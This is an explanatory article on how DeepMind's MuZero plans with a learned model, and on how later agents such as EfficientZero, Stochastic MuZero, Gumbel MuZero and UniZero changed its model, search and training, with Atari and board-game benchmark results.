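# The influence of Julian Schrittwieser's MuZero on later model-based reinforcement learning

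## How MuZero plans with a model it learns

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in November 2019. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes a situation, picks an action, receives a numerical reward that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Model-free methods learn directly from this experience which actions bring more reward. Model-based methods add a model that predicts what actions lead to, so the agent can test a course of action in the model before taking it. MuZero learns its model from experience and uses it to plan. In 2019 it planned well enough to match a program that had the rules of the game built in.

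Julian Schrittwieser was a staff software engineer at DeepMind when he discussed MuZero on Stack Overflow's *Podcast 317* (2021), and has since moved to the AI company Anthropic. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists him first among its twelve authors, but marks him, Ioannis Antonoglou, Thomas Hubert and David Silver as equal contributors.

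### What AlphaZero took from the rules

MuZero developed directly from AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that builds a tree of possible action sequences and searches deeper where results look promising. For each position, the network produced a policy, which is a probability of choosing each action, and a value, which is the total future reward expected from that position. In a board game, the value is effectively a prediction of who will win.

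AlphaZero's search used a simulator of the rules for three things. First, the simulator produced the position that followed each move the search tried. MuZero uses a learned function instead. Second, the simulator identified illegal moves, which the search excluded everywhere in the tree. MuZero excludes them only at the root, the real current position, where the environment can provide the list of legal moves. Its search can try illegal moves deeper in the tree, but the network soon learns not to predict them because they never occur in the games it trains on. Third, the simulator showed when a game had finished, so AlphaZero could stop searching there and use the true result. MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same value there.

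MuZero received a list of the legal moves at each real turn, so the common description of it as playing without the rules is not quite accurate. Schrittwieser has said that it can do without the list, because an agent free to make illegal moves learns that they lead to low value.

### Three learned functions

The model has three parts, which the paper labels h, g and f.

The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state, the network's internal numerical summary of the situation. In Go, the input is the last 8 board positions. In chess, it is the last 100, because some draws depend on a long history. For Atari games, it is the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions, because an action in these games does not always have a visible effect.

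The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and the immediate reward:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns the policy and the value:

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

To examine the plan "left, then jump", MuZero applies h once to the observations so far, giving s⁰. It applies g to s⁰ and "left" to get s¹ and a predicted reward, then applies g to s¹ and "jump" to get s² and another predicted reward. Applying f to s² gives an estimate of the rewards that might follow. MuZero uses no screen image or board after the first step. The function g is deterministic, so a given state and action always lead to the same next state. The 2019 paper left chance events to future work.

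### One search, step by step

Before each move, MuZero runs 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. A simulation is one pass from the root of the search tree to a new node and back.

It begins with selection. At each node the search picks the action with the highest score, where the score is, nearly enough,

Q(s,a) + 1.25 · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking action a, P is the probability the policy gives to a, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N(s) is the total number of tries from that node. (The full formula has a logarithmic term that stays close to zero in searches of this size.) Suppose the search has made 16 tries from a node. Action A has 9 tries, an average of 0.5 and a policy probability of 0.2, so it scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Action B has 3 tries, an average of 0.4 and a probability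 of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 + 0.375 = 0.775, and the search chooses B. As the search tries B more often, B's bonus shrinks and the choice comes to depend mainly on the averages. Because Atari rewards vary widely in size, MuZero first rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the current tree.

Selection ends when the search reaches an action it has not tried from the current node. In the expansion step, the search calls g once to compute the new latent state and its reward, calls f once to compute the policy and value for that state, and adds the state to the tree as a new node.

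Backup then carries the result towards the root. Later rewards count for less, by a discount γ for each step, which MuZero set at 0.997 in Atari and at 1 in board games. Take a path of two actions with predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and a value of 10 at the new node. Seen from the middle node, the return is 1 + 0.997 × 10 = 10.97. Seen from the root, it is

0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 10 ≈ 10.94

The search updates a running average with each return and adds one to each visit count along the path. If three earlier simulations had given the root an average of 9, the new average is about 9.48.

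After the simulations, each root action's share of the visits gives the search policy π, and the root's average return is the search value ν. The agent samples its real move from π. *MuZero Intuition* (Schrittwieser, 2020) compares the network's own policy to a human player's first guess after a quick glance at the board. The search combines many value estimates to produce a better policy, which the network then learns to predict.

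### Training over five steps

The agent stores every game it plays: observations, actions, rewards and the results of its searches. A training step picks a stored moment t, applies h to the observations up to that moment, and then applies g five times in a row, feeding in the actions that the agent really took. At each step k the training compares the model's predictions with what the record holds for time t + k. With K = 5 the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is

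lₜ(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The letters r, v and p stand for the model's reward, value and policy, and each has its own target:

- **Reward:** u is the reward the agent actually observed. Board games pay nothing until the end, so MuZero drops this term there.
- **Value:** z is the final result in board games (a loss, draw or win, scored −1, 0 or +1). In Atari it is the sum of the next ten observed rewards plus the search value ten steps on, all discounted: zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ, with n = 10.
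- **Policy:** π is the search policy, the visit shares from the search that the agent ran at that moment.

The last term, c‖θ‖², penalizes large network weights θ. Training updates all three functions together. The gradient from an error in the value predicted at the fifth step passes back through every application of g and into h, so training shapes the latent states to carry the information required for later predictions.

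### Why the latent state need not resemble the game

MuZero's loss does not compare latent states with screens or boards. Earlier model-based agents mostly learned to predict future observations, and in Atari they lagged behind good model-free methods. Much of a screen doesn't affect the score, and a model that must reproduce all of it uses most of its capacity on detail that planning never uses. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) compares this to the weather, where knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of raindrops.

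MuZero's model is meant to be value equivalent, which means it must predict rewards and values correctly but need not predict anything else, including observations. The idea predates MuZero. The predictron, published in 2017, learned a model of this kind to predict value, but it had no actions to choose between. Value prediction networks, from the same year, added actions and a simple lookahead search, but had no learned policy to guide the search. The MuZero paper calls them perhaps its closest precursor.

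A formal account came after the algorithm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman operator, which performs one step of lookahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, it gives

Tπv(s) = E[ r(s,A) + γv(S′) ]

that is, the expected immediate reward plus the discounted number attached to the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if this calculation comes out the same in both. Enlarging the two sets leaves fewer models that qualify. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment survives, and the freedom to ignore detail has gone.

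In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the model give each policy its true long-run value. Even when this requirement covers every policy, many different models can meet it, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. The model can be entirely wrong about any part of the state that never affects value, such as the background of an image. They also show that, under mild assumptions, minimizing MuZero's loss minimizes an upper bound on a model's error by this standard.

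The result shows how a model can leave out most of the world and still support perfect planning, but it does not guarantee that a trained MuZero has such a model. The theorem requires the model to give correct values for every deterministic policy. Grimm and colleagues note that leaving out even one can make planning fail if it is the only optimal policy. MuZero learns from games played by its own successive policies, a far smaller set than the theorem requires.

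### The results of 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go with a smaller network at each node of the tree. AlphaZero was already far beyond human players, so the important finding was that MuZero could learn the rules from play and still end up at least as strong.

Atari, by contrast, tested MuZero in a domain where model-free agents had always led. Researchers usually report results on its 57 games as human-normalized scores, with random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scores about 307 points and the human 6,952; MuZero scored 243,401, or 3,659%. After 20 billion frames of experience per game, its median score over the 57 games was 2,041%. The previous best agent, the model-free R2D2, had reached 1,921% with 37.5 billion frames, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games.

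The median score hides MuZero's failures on some games. MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge (human score 4,753), 0 on Pitfall (6,464) and 0.4 on Venture (1,188). Rewards in these games are rare and require long sequences of correct moves. An agent that never reaches the first reward learns only from zero rewards, so a search through its model finds no branch better than another. Planning with a learned model made good use of rewards the agent had already found but did little to find new ones. R2D2, which does not plan, scored about 2,000 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Venture.

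### Reanalyze and learning from fixed datasets

Twenty billion frames is a lot of play, so the 2019 paper included a second version built for sample efficiency, meaning good performance after a given amount of experience. This version, MuZero Reanalyze, reruns the search on stored games with the latest network. The observations, actions and rewards don't change, but a better network improves the search, which gives a better policy target for the same position. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as refreshing the supervision attached to old experience, and ranks it among the main reasons for the data efficiency of MuZero-style agents.

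In the 2019 experiments, these fresh policies were the targets in 80% of updates, though Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the share of re-planning as 90% in their announcement a year later. Training also used each stored state about twenty times as often as before. With 200 million frames per game, a hundredth of the full number, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 731%. The best earlier agent with that many frames, LASER, reached 431%.

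In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) made the share of reanalyzed targets, which are recomputed from old games, adjustable. The agent learns only from fresh play at 0% and only from a fixed dataset at 100%, where it never interacts with the environment. Learning from a fixed dataset is known as offline reinforcement learning, and they called this version MuZero Unplugged. At 99.5%, the agent reached a human-normalized median of 127% on 20 million frames. They also raised the 200-million-frame median to 1,006%, but a newer network design and optimizer account for most of that gain, since their comparable run without them reached 693%.

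The offline test used recorded play from DQN, an older model-free agent, on 46 Atari games. On a scale where 100% is the DQN agent's performance, MuZero Unplugged had a median score of 265%, against 156% for the strongest rival method tested. It matched or beat DQN in 44 games. Search helped in both training and play. The network's policy, trained on reanalyzed targets but used without search during play, reached 203%.

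On nine simulated robot-control tasks, it averaged 602 points out of 1,000, compared with 487 for the best earlier method in the benchmark. It did worst on one of the simplest tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart, where it scored 343 and another method scored 869. The dataset for that task held only 40 episodes, and the model overfitted them.

Small datasets are a general problem for offline planning because the search can consider actions the data doesn't cover, leaving the model's predictions about them unsupported. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) examined this and other weaknesses, including those in environments with chance events and under tight computing budgets. Its alternative kept a learned model but replaced the tree search with a one-step lookahead to judge which actions were better than average. On the Atari data, this method outperformed MuZero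 Unplugged by 43%, and it reached a score of 150% in 1 hour, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged on the same hardware.

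## Changes to the learned model: EfficientZero and Stochastic MuZero

MuZero's model had two weaknesses that were mostly not apparent in its first results. It learned only from rewards, values and search policies, which is enough over 20 billion frames of play but not over a few hours. It also allowed only one outcome for each action, which suits chess but not a game with dice. EfficientZero (2021) added more training signal for the model, and Stochastic MuZero (2022) enabled it to represent chance events.

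### EfficientZero's three changes

The usual test of learning from little data is Atari 100k, a set of 26 Atari games with 100,000 agent steps in each, or about two hours of play. The human tester whose scores serve as the reference also had about two hours to practise. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran MuZero Reanalyze on this test and got a median human-normalized score of 0.227, where 1 is the human's level. SPR (Self-Predictive Representations), a model-free agent, had reached 0.415. The team then made three changes to MuZero and called the result EfficientZero.

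The most important change adds a training target. With little data, MuZero's three existing targets give the model a weak signal. The reward is often zero, the value target is noisy because it depends on the network's own estimates, and the policy target comes from a search that used the same poor model. But the stored game also contains the next screen. Applying the representation function h to that screen gives a latent state of at least a few hundred numbers, and the dynamics function g ought to have predicted it. EfficientZero trains g to do so with a consistency loss:

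L = −cos( P₂(P₁(ŝₜ₊₁)), P₁(sₜ₊₁) )

Here ŝₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ) is the predicted state, sₜ₊₁ = h(oₜ₊₁) is the encoding of the real next observation, and P₁ and P₂ are small extra networks. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the loss is lowest when the prediction and encoding agree. Training holds the encoding fixed as a target and adjusts the prediction, because otherwise the network could minimize the loss by giving every observation the same latent state. EfficientZero applies the loss at each of the five steps it unrolls.

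This moves away from strict value equivalence, because the predicted state must now match whatever h encodes from the next screen, including details that don't affect the score. The model still doesn't have to predict pixels. To see what the consistency loss changed, Ye and colleagues froze models trained with and without it and fitted a decoder to turn latent states back into screens. The decoder could rebuild the current screen for both models, but it could rebuild future screens from predicted states only for the model trained with the loss. Without the loss, the states that g produced had drifted away from those that h produces.

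Another change concerns the timing of rewards. In Pong, if the paddle stays still while the ball flies past, it is easy to predict that the player will lose a point but hard to predict at exactly which step. MuZero has to predict a reward for every step, and its errors add up as the search goes deeper. But the search only needs the total, since the return from a branch k steps deep is

(r¹ + γr² + … + γᵏ⁻¹rᵏ) + γᵏvᵏ

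EfficientZero predicts the sum in brackets, called the value prefix, directly from the whole sequence of predicted states. It uses an LSTM, a type of network that keeps a running memory. Ye and colleagues tested this on 100,000 steps of Pong played by a half-trained model. A network that predicted each reward separately fitted the training data better, but the network that predicted the value prefix had a much smaller error on held-out data when they unrolled the model five steps.

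The remaining change deals with out-of-date value targets. The rewards in MuZero's target come from a stored game, so they depend on what the agent did at the time. If an early version of the agent walked into an enemy three steps later, the target marks the position down even if the current agent would step aside. An agent with little data has to reuse old games many times, which makes the problem worse. EfficientZero takes only l real rewards, with a smaller l for older games, and gets the rest from a fresh search with the current network:

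zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₜ₊ₗ + γˡνₜ₊ₗ

In the game Up'n Down, this off-policy correction cut the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569 for play from early in training. It doubles the computation needed to recompute targets.

### The Atari 100k scores

EfficientZero was the first agent to pass the human reference in both mean and median after two hours of play. Ye and colleagues compared it with their own version of MuZero under the same settings, and also removed each change in turn:

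| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| SPR | 0.704 | 0.415 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
| EfficientZero without consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| EfficientZero without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| EfficientZero without off-policy correction | 1.47 | 0.84 |

The older agent DQN had reached a similar level, with a mean of 2.20 and a median of 0.959, but needed 500 times as much data.

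A few games account for much of EfficientZero's mean normalized score of 1.943. Breakout and Demon Attack together contribute more than 40% of it. In Breakout, EfficientZero scored 414 against the human's 30.5, a normalized score of 14.3. The median is a better guide to the typical game, and EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26. In others it barely progressed, scoring 97 in Private Eye, where the human scored 69,571, and 296 in Frostbite, where the human scored 4,335 and SPR 1,822.

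### Whether the gain comes from planning

Removing the consistency loss hurt EfficientZero's performance far more than removing either of the other changes. One could therefore object that EfficientZero succeeded by learning better representations of the screen, and that planning contributed little. Results from SPR partly support this objection. SPR trains with a very similar loss, but it uses its predictions of future latent states only to improve the network and never searches through them. It still beat MuZero, and it outscored EfficientZero in nine of the 26 games.

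The table suggests that the loss and the search each make the other more effective. SPR, which has the loss but no search, reached a median of 0.415, and EfficientZero without the loss reached 0.340. EfficientZero with both reached 1.090. The decoder experiment offers a possible reason, since a search through predicted states can only be as good as those states. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because SPR differs from EfficientZero in many other ways and the table has no agent that keeps all three changes and drops only the search.

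Two years later, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) posed a stronger challenge in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, which introduced BBF, a model-free agent that descends from SPR and keeps its loss. They measured performance by the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs and so ignores extreme results like Breakout's. BBF scored above 1 on this measure, about level with EfficientZero, while using at most a quarter of the computing time. It took about six hours per game on a single graphics processor.

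BBF shows that an agent can reach human-level scores in two hours of play without any search, but this can't be credited to the self-supervised loss alone because BBF also changed much else. It used a 15-layer network with layers four times the usual width, made eight learning updates for every step of play, and regularly pushed its weights partway back towards random values to stop them overfitting to early experience. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, ranks BBF's ingredients by importance, with the larger network first and the self-predictive loss sixth. But a larger network does not help by itself. When Schwarzer and colleagues widened the network of SR-SPR, BBF's immediate predecessor, its performance peaked at one to two times the normal width.

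EfficientZero is therefore good evidence that planning can work with very little data once the model is accurate enough, but it gives little reason to think that such results require planning. Both agents learn more from each frame, but EfficientZero does so partly by searching, which takes more computation.

The small dataset may also explain the consistency loss's large effect. In an online discussion of EfficientZero, one commenter argued that a network trained on so few frames can easily overfit, and that an extra prediction task helps prevent this. Overfitting is less of a problem with the 200 million frames of the standard Atari test, so the commenter expected the loss to help much less there, and possibly to hurt performance by making the network use capacity on irrelevant detail. Ye and colleagues did find that the loss sped up training when data were plentiful, but this is compatible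 with the commenter's prediction, which concerns the agent's final performance.

### Stochastic MuZero and chance events

EfficientZero left MuZero's other weakness alone, since its dynamics function still returns a single next state. A small example shows what this can cost. Suppose an action leads to one of two equally likely situations, and each needs a different reply. The right reply is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. A model with only one next state has to use it for both situations, so the search must settle on a reply before it can tell them apart. Either reply is right half the time, and the plan is worth

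0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

An agent that first sees which situation has come about can always choose the right reply, so the action is really worth

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

If some other action offered a certain 0.5, a search over fixed plans would prefer it and give up half a point on average.

A forerunner of the solution came from Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, who ran a tree search over both the agent's actions and a learned set of codes for the environment's possible responses. Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022), in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, developed the idea into Stochastic MuZero, which splits each step of the model in two. An action first leads to an afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted but before chance has intervened. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved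 and before the opponent rolls. A chance outcome then turns the afterstate into the next state:

afterstate = φ(s, a)

s′ = g(afterstate, c)

The chance code c stands for one possible outcome. Another new function, ψ, takes the afterstate and returns its value and the probability of each code.

The search tree now alternates between two kinds of node. At a decision node, the search picks an action using the same score as in MuZero. At a chance node, it samples a code according to the probabilities from ψ. Over many simulations, the tree grows separate branches for the different outcomes, and each branch can have its own best reply. In the example above, the search would find the right reply on both branches and value the action at 1.

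The model has to learn the possible chance events without being given a list. During training, an encoder network converts the observations that followed into one code from a fixed set. The dynamics function uses this code to predict the next state, while ψ learns to predict the probability of each code without seeing those observations. During search, future observations are unavailable, so the agent relies on ψ alone. The extra loss has three terms: the error in the afterstate's value, the error in the predicted code probabilities, and a penalty that keeps the encoder's output close to the code it selects. The model is also trained with the usual MuZero loss, which encourages the codes to capture the differences that matter for rewards, values and policies.

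Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post also called *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, reported that after training, the model used a single code in Go, where nothing is random. In backgammon, it used 21, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

In 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, Stochastic MuZero outperformed the best earlier agents, even though they had a simulator of the game and it did not. It also beat ordinary MuZero by a wide margin. In backgammon, it outperformed the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg, which examines several million positions per move on average, while using a far smaller search. Its play improved as it ran more simulations. In Go, which has no randomness, it matched MuZero, so modelling chance did not weaken its play there.

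Schrittwieser pointed out that the method also applies to hidden information, since an opponent's unseen cards look random to the agent. However, the full board is always visible in the three games he reported on.

### EfficientZero V2 and the lead on Atari 100k

EfficientZero could choose only from a short list of separate actions, but a robot arm can turn each joint by any amount. For their robot-control tests in 2021, Ye and colleagues had to divide each dimension of movement into five fixed settings and use only three simple tasks. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to a short list of actions. Its agent samples possible actions, some from its current policy and some from a flatter version that makes unlikely actions more probable. It then compares them using a form of Gumbel search, which needs fewer simulations than MuZero's search.

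EfficientZero V2 also changed the value targets again. The first EfficientZero's corrected targets still included some rewards from old games. Version 2 can instead average the value estimates from a new search, which uses rewards predicted with the current model and policy. This avoids outdated decisions but makes the targets depend more on the model's accuracy. Reanalyze already runs this search to refresh the policy targets, so the new value targets need no extra computation.

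EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks across Atari and simulated robot control, with 50,000 to 200,000 steps of experience. DreamerV3, the best-known rival approach to model-based learning, trains a policy on imagined play inside its world model and does not search before it acts.

It is not settled whether EfficientZero V2 or BBF now leads on Atari 100k. Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2 surpassed or closely matched the previous best in each group of tasks, including Atari. In the same year, *Reinforcement Learning* named BBF as the state of the art. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports a mean of 2.247 and a median of 0.917 for BBF, which is a higher mean but a lower median than the original EfficientZero's. BBF outscores the human in 12 games, while the original EfficientZero does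 so in 14. Researchers are still extending BBF. For example, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) combines it with an ensemble of networks.

Newer agents have not always scored higher. In a June 2026 comparison, *NASDAQ* reports a mean of 0.93 for its own method and 1.25 for DreamerV3, both well below the 1.943 that Ye and colleagues reported in 2021.

### UniZero and COMET

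The consistency loss has a weakness when one observation doesn't show everything the agent needs. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A predicted latent state could carry that information forward from earlier frames, but the consistency loss pulls it towards an encoding of one observation, which lacks that information. In *UniZero* (2024), researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner institutions tested this. MuZero with the consistency loss learned Pong quickly when each input contained four frames, but failed to learn it within 500,000 steps when each contained only one.

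The UniZero agent encodes only the current observation in each latent state and uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to process the sequence of recent states and actions. The transformer's predictions of the next state, reward, policy and value can all draw on this history, so the consistency loss no longer erases it. UniZero still uses MuZero's tree search. In UniZero's experiments, adding a loss for reconstructing the screen brought no improvement.

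UniZero did much better than MuZero on a memory test in which the agent must recall a colour it saw earlier. With one network trained on eight Atari games at once, UniZero reached a mean human-normalized score of 0.455, compared with 0.219 for MuZero and 0.322 for separate UniZero networks trained on one game each. These scores are far below human level, so they are better evidence that the design shares learning between games than that it plays any one game well. On the standard Atari 100k test, UniZero had a higher median score than the team's reproduction of MuZero.

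*Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) builds on UniZero and replaces its single latent state with a set of slots, each meant to hold one object in the scene. Its agent, COMET, combines the chosen action with each slot separately, predicts how each slot will change, and learns how much weight to give each object in its policy and value. The slots come from an image encoder that is trained on random play and then frozen. MuZero learned its latent states entirely from reward, value and policy errors, whereas COMET's division of a scene into objects is fixed before the agent learns about rewards.

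Vakhitov and colleagues tested COMET on eight tasks, including robot manipulation and a shooting game, but not on Atari 100k. Early in training, its average score was higher than those of UniZero and the object-based rivals. The results varied with the quality of the slots. COMET learned faster and finished ahead on two tasks that involve comparing simple shapes. In the tasks where COMET had to push or lift a cube, the encoder sometimes put the cube and the background into the same slot, and an object-based version of Dreamer did better.

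## The cost of search: Gumbel MuZero, open-source versions and reproduction attempts

Training MuZero took a lot of computation because it planned each move. In Go, it ran 800 simulations per move, which required about 800 calls to the dynamics function and as many to the prediction function. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) to generate games of self-play and 16 to train the network. For each Atari game, they used 32 for self-play and 8 for training. Atari needed fewer chips for self-play because its searches were shorter and the dynamics function was small compared with the representation function.

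An Atari run took 12 hours on the 40 TPUs listed in the MuZero paper. That is 480 TPU-hours per game, or about 27,000 for a single run of all 57 games. Ye and colleagues later reported 64 TPUs per game rather than 40.

### Why a short search gives a poor target

Running fewer simulations saves computation but damages the policy target, which is each action's share of the visits. If a search in Go runs only two simulations and tries a different move in each, the target gives each of those moves a probability of 50%, even if one turned out much worse, and gives the other 360 possible actions zero.

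Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, looked for a search that would always do at least as well, on average, as the policy network it started from. In their example of a search that does worse, the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the actions' true values are 0, 0 and 1. An agent that samples from the network's policy earns 0.2 on average. An agent that uses two simulations to test the two most probable actions never tries the third, so it earns 0. AlphaZero and MuZero add random noise to the policy at the root so that the search tries a wider range of actions, but the noise can also make an already optimal policy worse.

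MuZero can learn from visit counts even when each search has fewer simulations than there are actions. In the 2019 experiments, it learned an effective policy for Ms. Pac-Man, which has 8 possible actions, with 6 simulations per move, though it did much better with more. Danihelka and colleagues, who counted 18 actions for Atari, found that MuZero failed to learn the game with 4 simulations or fewer. Six may have been enough because the root noise changes which actions the search tries, so many searches together cover more actions than any one of them.

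### How Gumbel MuZero searches

Gumbel MuZero starts by choosing which actions to test. The network gives each action a score called a logit, which is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant. The search adds a random number g, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to each logit and keeps the m actions with the highest totals. The action with the highest total is a sample from the network's policy, the next highest is a sample from the policy over the remaining actions, and so on. This is sampling without replacement, so the m actions are all different.

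Once the search has estimated a value q for each candidate, the agent picks the action with the highest

g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is a function that increases with q. The agent must use the same g as before. Suppose A had the highest g + logit, so the network alone would have chosen it, but the agent now picks B. B started behind A, so it can only have overtaken A by having a higher value. The search therefore never replaces the network's choice with a worse action, and on average the agent does at least as well as the network. In the three-action example, a sample of two candidates includes the good action about 49% of the time, so the agent can earn up to 0.49 instead of 0.2.

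This guarantee assumes that the search evaluates actions correctly. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on the method, lists reliable value estimates among its conditions. Gumbel MuZero gets its values from a learned model, so the guarantee can fail when that model is wrong.

When Gumbel MuZero has more simulations than candidate actions, it must also divide the simulations among the candidates. MuZero's usual selection formula is designed to keep choosing good actions throughout the search. This is unnecessary at the root, where only the final choice affects the real game, so Gumbel MuZero uses sequential halving there instead. This method divides the simulations equally between rounds, gives every remaining candidate the same number within a round, and drops the lower-scoring half at the end of each round.

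With 4 candidates and 8 simulations, the search runs two rounds of 4 simulations. Each candidate gets one visit in the first round. The best two then get two more each, and the agent plays the one with the higher score. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applied the AlphaZero version of the method to chemical engineering, with a larger search of 200 simulations. That search gives 16 candidates 3 simulations each, then cuts them to 8 with 6 each, 4 with 12 each, and 2 with 28 each.

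Danihelka and colleagues set σ as

σ(q) = (50 + N) · c · q

where N is the number of visits to the most visited action, and c is 1 in board games. After one visit each, q has a weight of 51. A lead of 0.1 in value then adds 5.1 to an action's score, enough to overcome a probability about 160 times lower. In Atari, they set c to 0.1. In Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything that matters, a large c made the agent ignore useful knowledge in the logits, and it scored worse.

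The remaining problem is the training target. Gumbel MuZero replaces visit shares with

π′ = softmax(logit + σ(completed q))

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. "Completed" means that actions the search visited keep their estimated values, while every unvisited action gets v, an estimate of what the current policy would earn from that position. The target raises a visited action's probability relative to the unvisited ones if the action's value is above v, and lowers it if the value is below v.

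For example, suppose the probabilities are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search visits the first two actions once each. It estimates their values at 0.4 and 0.6, and v is 0.5. If σ multiplies values by 10, the new target is about 0.15, 0.68 and 0.17, whereas visit shares would have given 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The new target favors the better of the two visited actions and doesn't penalize the third just because the search didn't visit it.

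### Results with very few simulations

On a 9×9 Go board, Danihelka and colleagues trained agents with between 2 and 200 simulations per move, then tested them all with 800. MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. The Go comparison had only two training runs per setting, but they found the same pattern over ten runs in Ms. Pac-Man, with Gumbel MuZero learning from 2 simulations.

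In the Atari experiments with 18 simulations or fewer, the agent visited each candidate once and did no sequential halving, so the improvement must have come from the Gumbel sampling and the new target. Sequential halving is useful when the agent runs more simulations. In 9×9 Go with 200 simulations, restricting the search to 4 candidates slowed learning, and the other Go experiments used up to 16.

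The new search made much less difference when MuZero could already run many simulations per move. In 19×19 Go with 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero's strength. Its main benefit is therefore that researchers can train an agent with far fewer simulations. Collecting experience and training the network still take computation, and the 9×9 Go agents still used 800 simulations when tested.

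Researchers have continued to use the method. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses its AlphaZero version, which searches with the game's real rules, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses that version as a baseline in chess and 9×9 Go.

Even a search with two simulations needs the network to give every possible action a probability, which becomes impractical when actions have many dimensions. A robot with six joints and five settings for each has 15,625 possible actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which draws a small set of actions from the policy and searches only those. The search result then trains the policy, so later samples should contain better actions. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* combines this approach with Gumbel search.

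### Open-source versions

DeepMind published the 2019 paper with pseudocode and the data behind its charts, but anyone rebuilding MuZero still had to write a working system that could play, search and train at the same time. In 2022, DeepMind released mctx, a library containing the tree search that Danihelka and colleagues used. Researchers who use it don't have to write the search, but they must still supply the model and the training system.

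Werner Duvaud and Aurèle Hainaut started muzero-general, a complete version of MuZero, in 2019. Ye and colleagues judged in 2021 that it and another early version could handle only simple environments such as CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole and receives a few numbers instead of an image. They intended their own EfficientZero code to fill that gap. It runs many searches in parallel, uses C++ for the tree operations and runs the neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs). Reanalyze was the main bottleneck because it required extra searches.

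*LightZero* (Niu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) combines nine algorithms in one toolkit and tests them in more than 20 environments, including Atari, board games and simulated robots. The algorithms include AlphaZero, MuZero, EfficientZero and the Sampled, Stochastic and Gumbel versions of MuZero. LightZero splits training into separate parts for data collection, data preparation, learning and evaluation, so researchers can change one without rewriting the rest. In August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still listed it alongside the main MuZero variants as a general toolkit and benchmark. *MiniZero* (2023), a similar project, compares AlphaZero and MuZero on Go, Othello and Atari.

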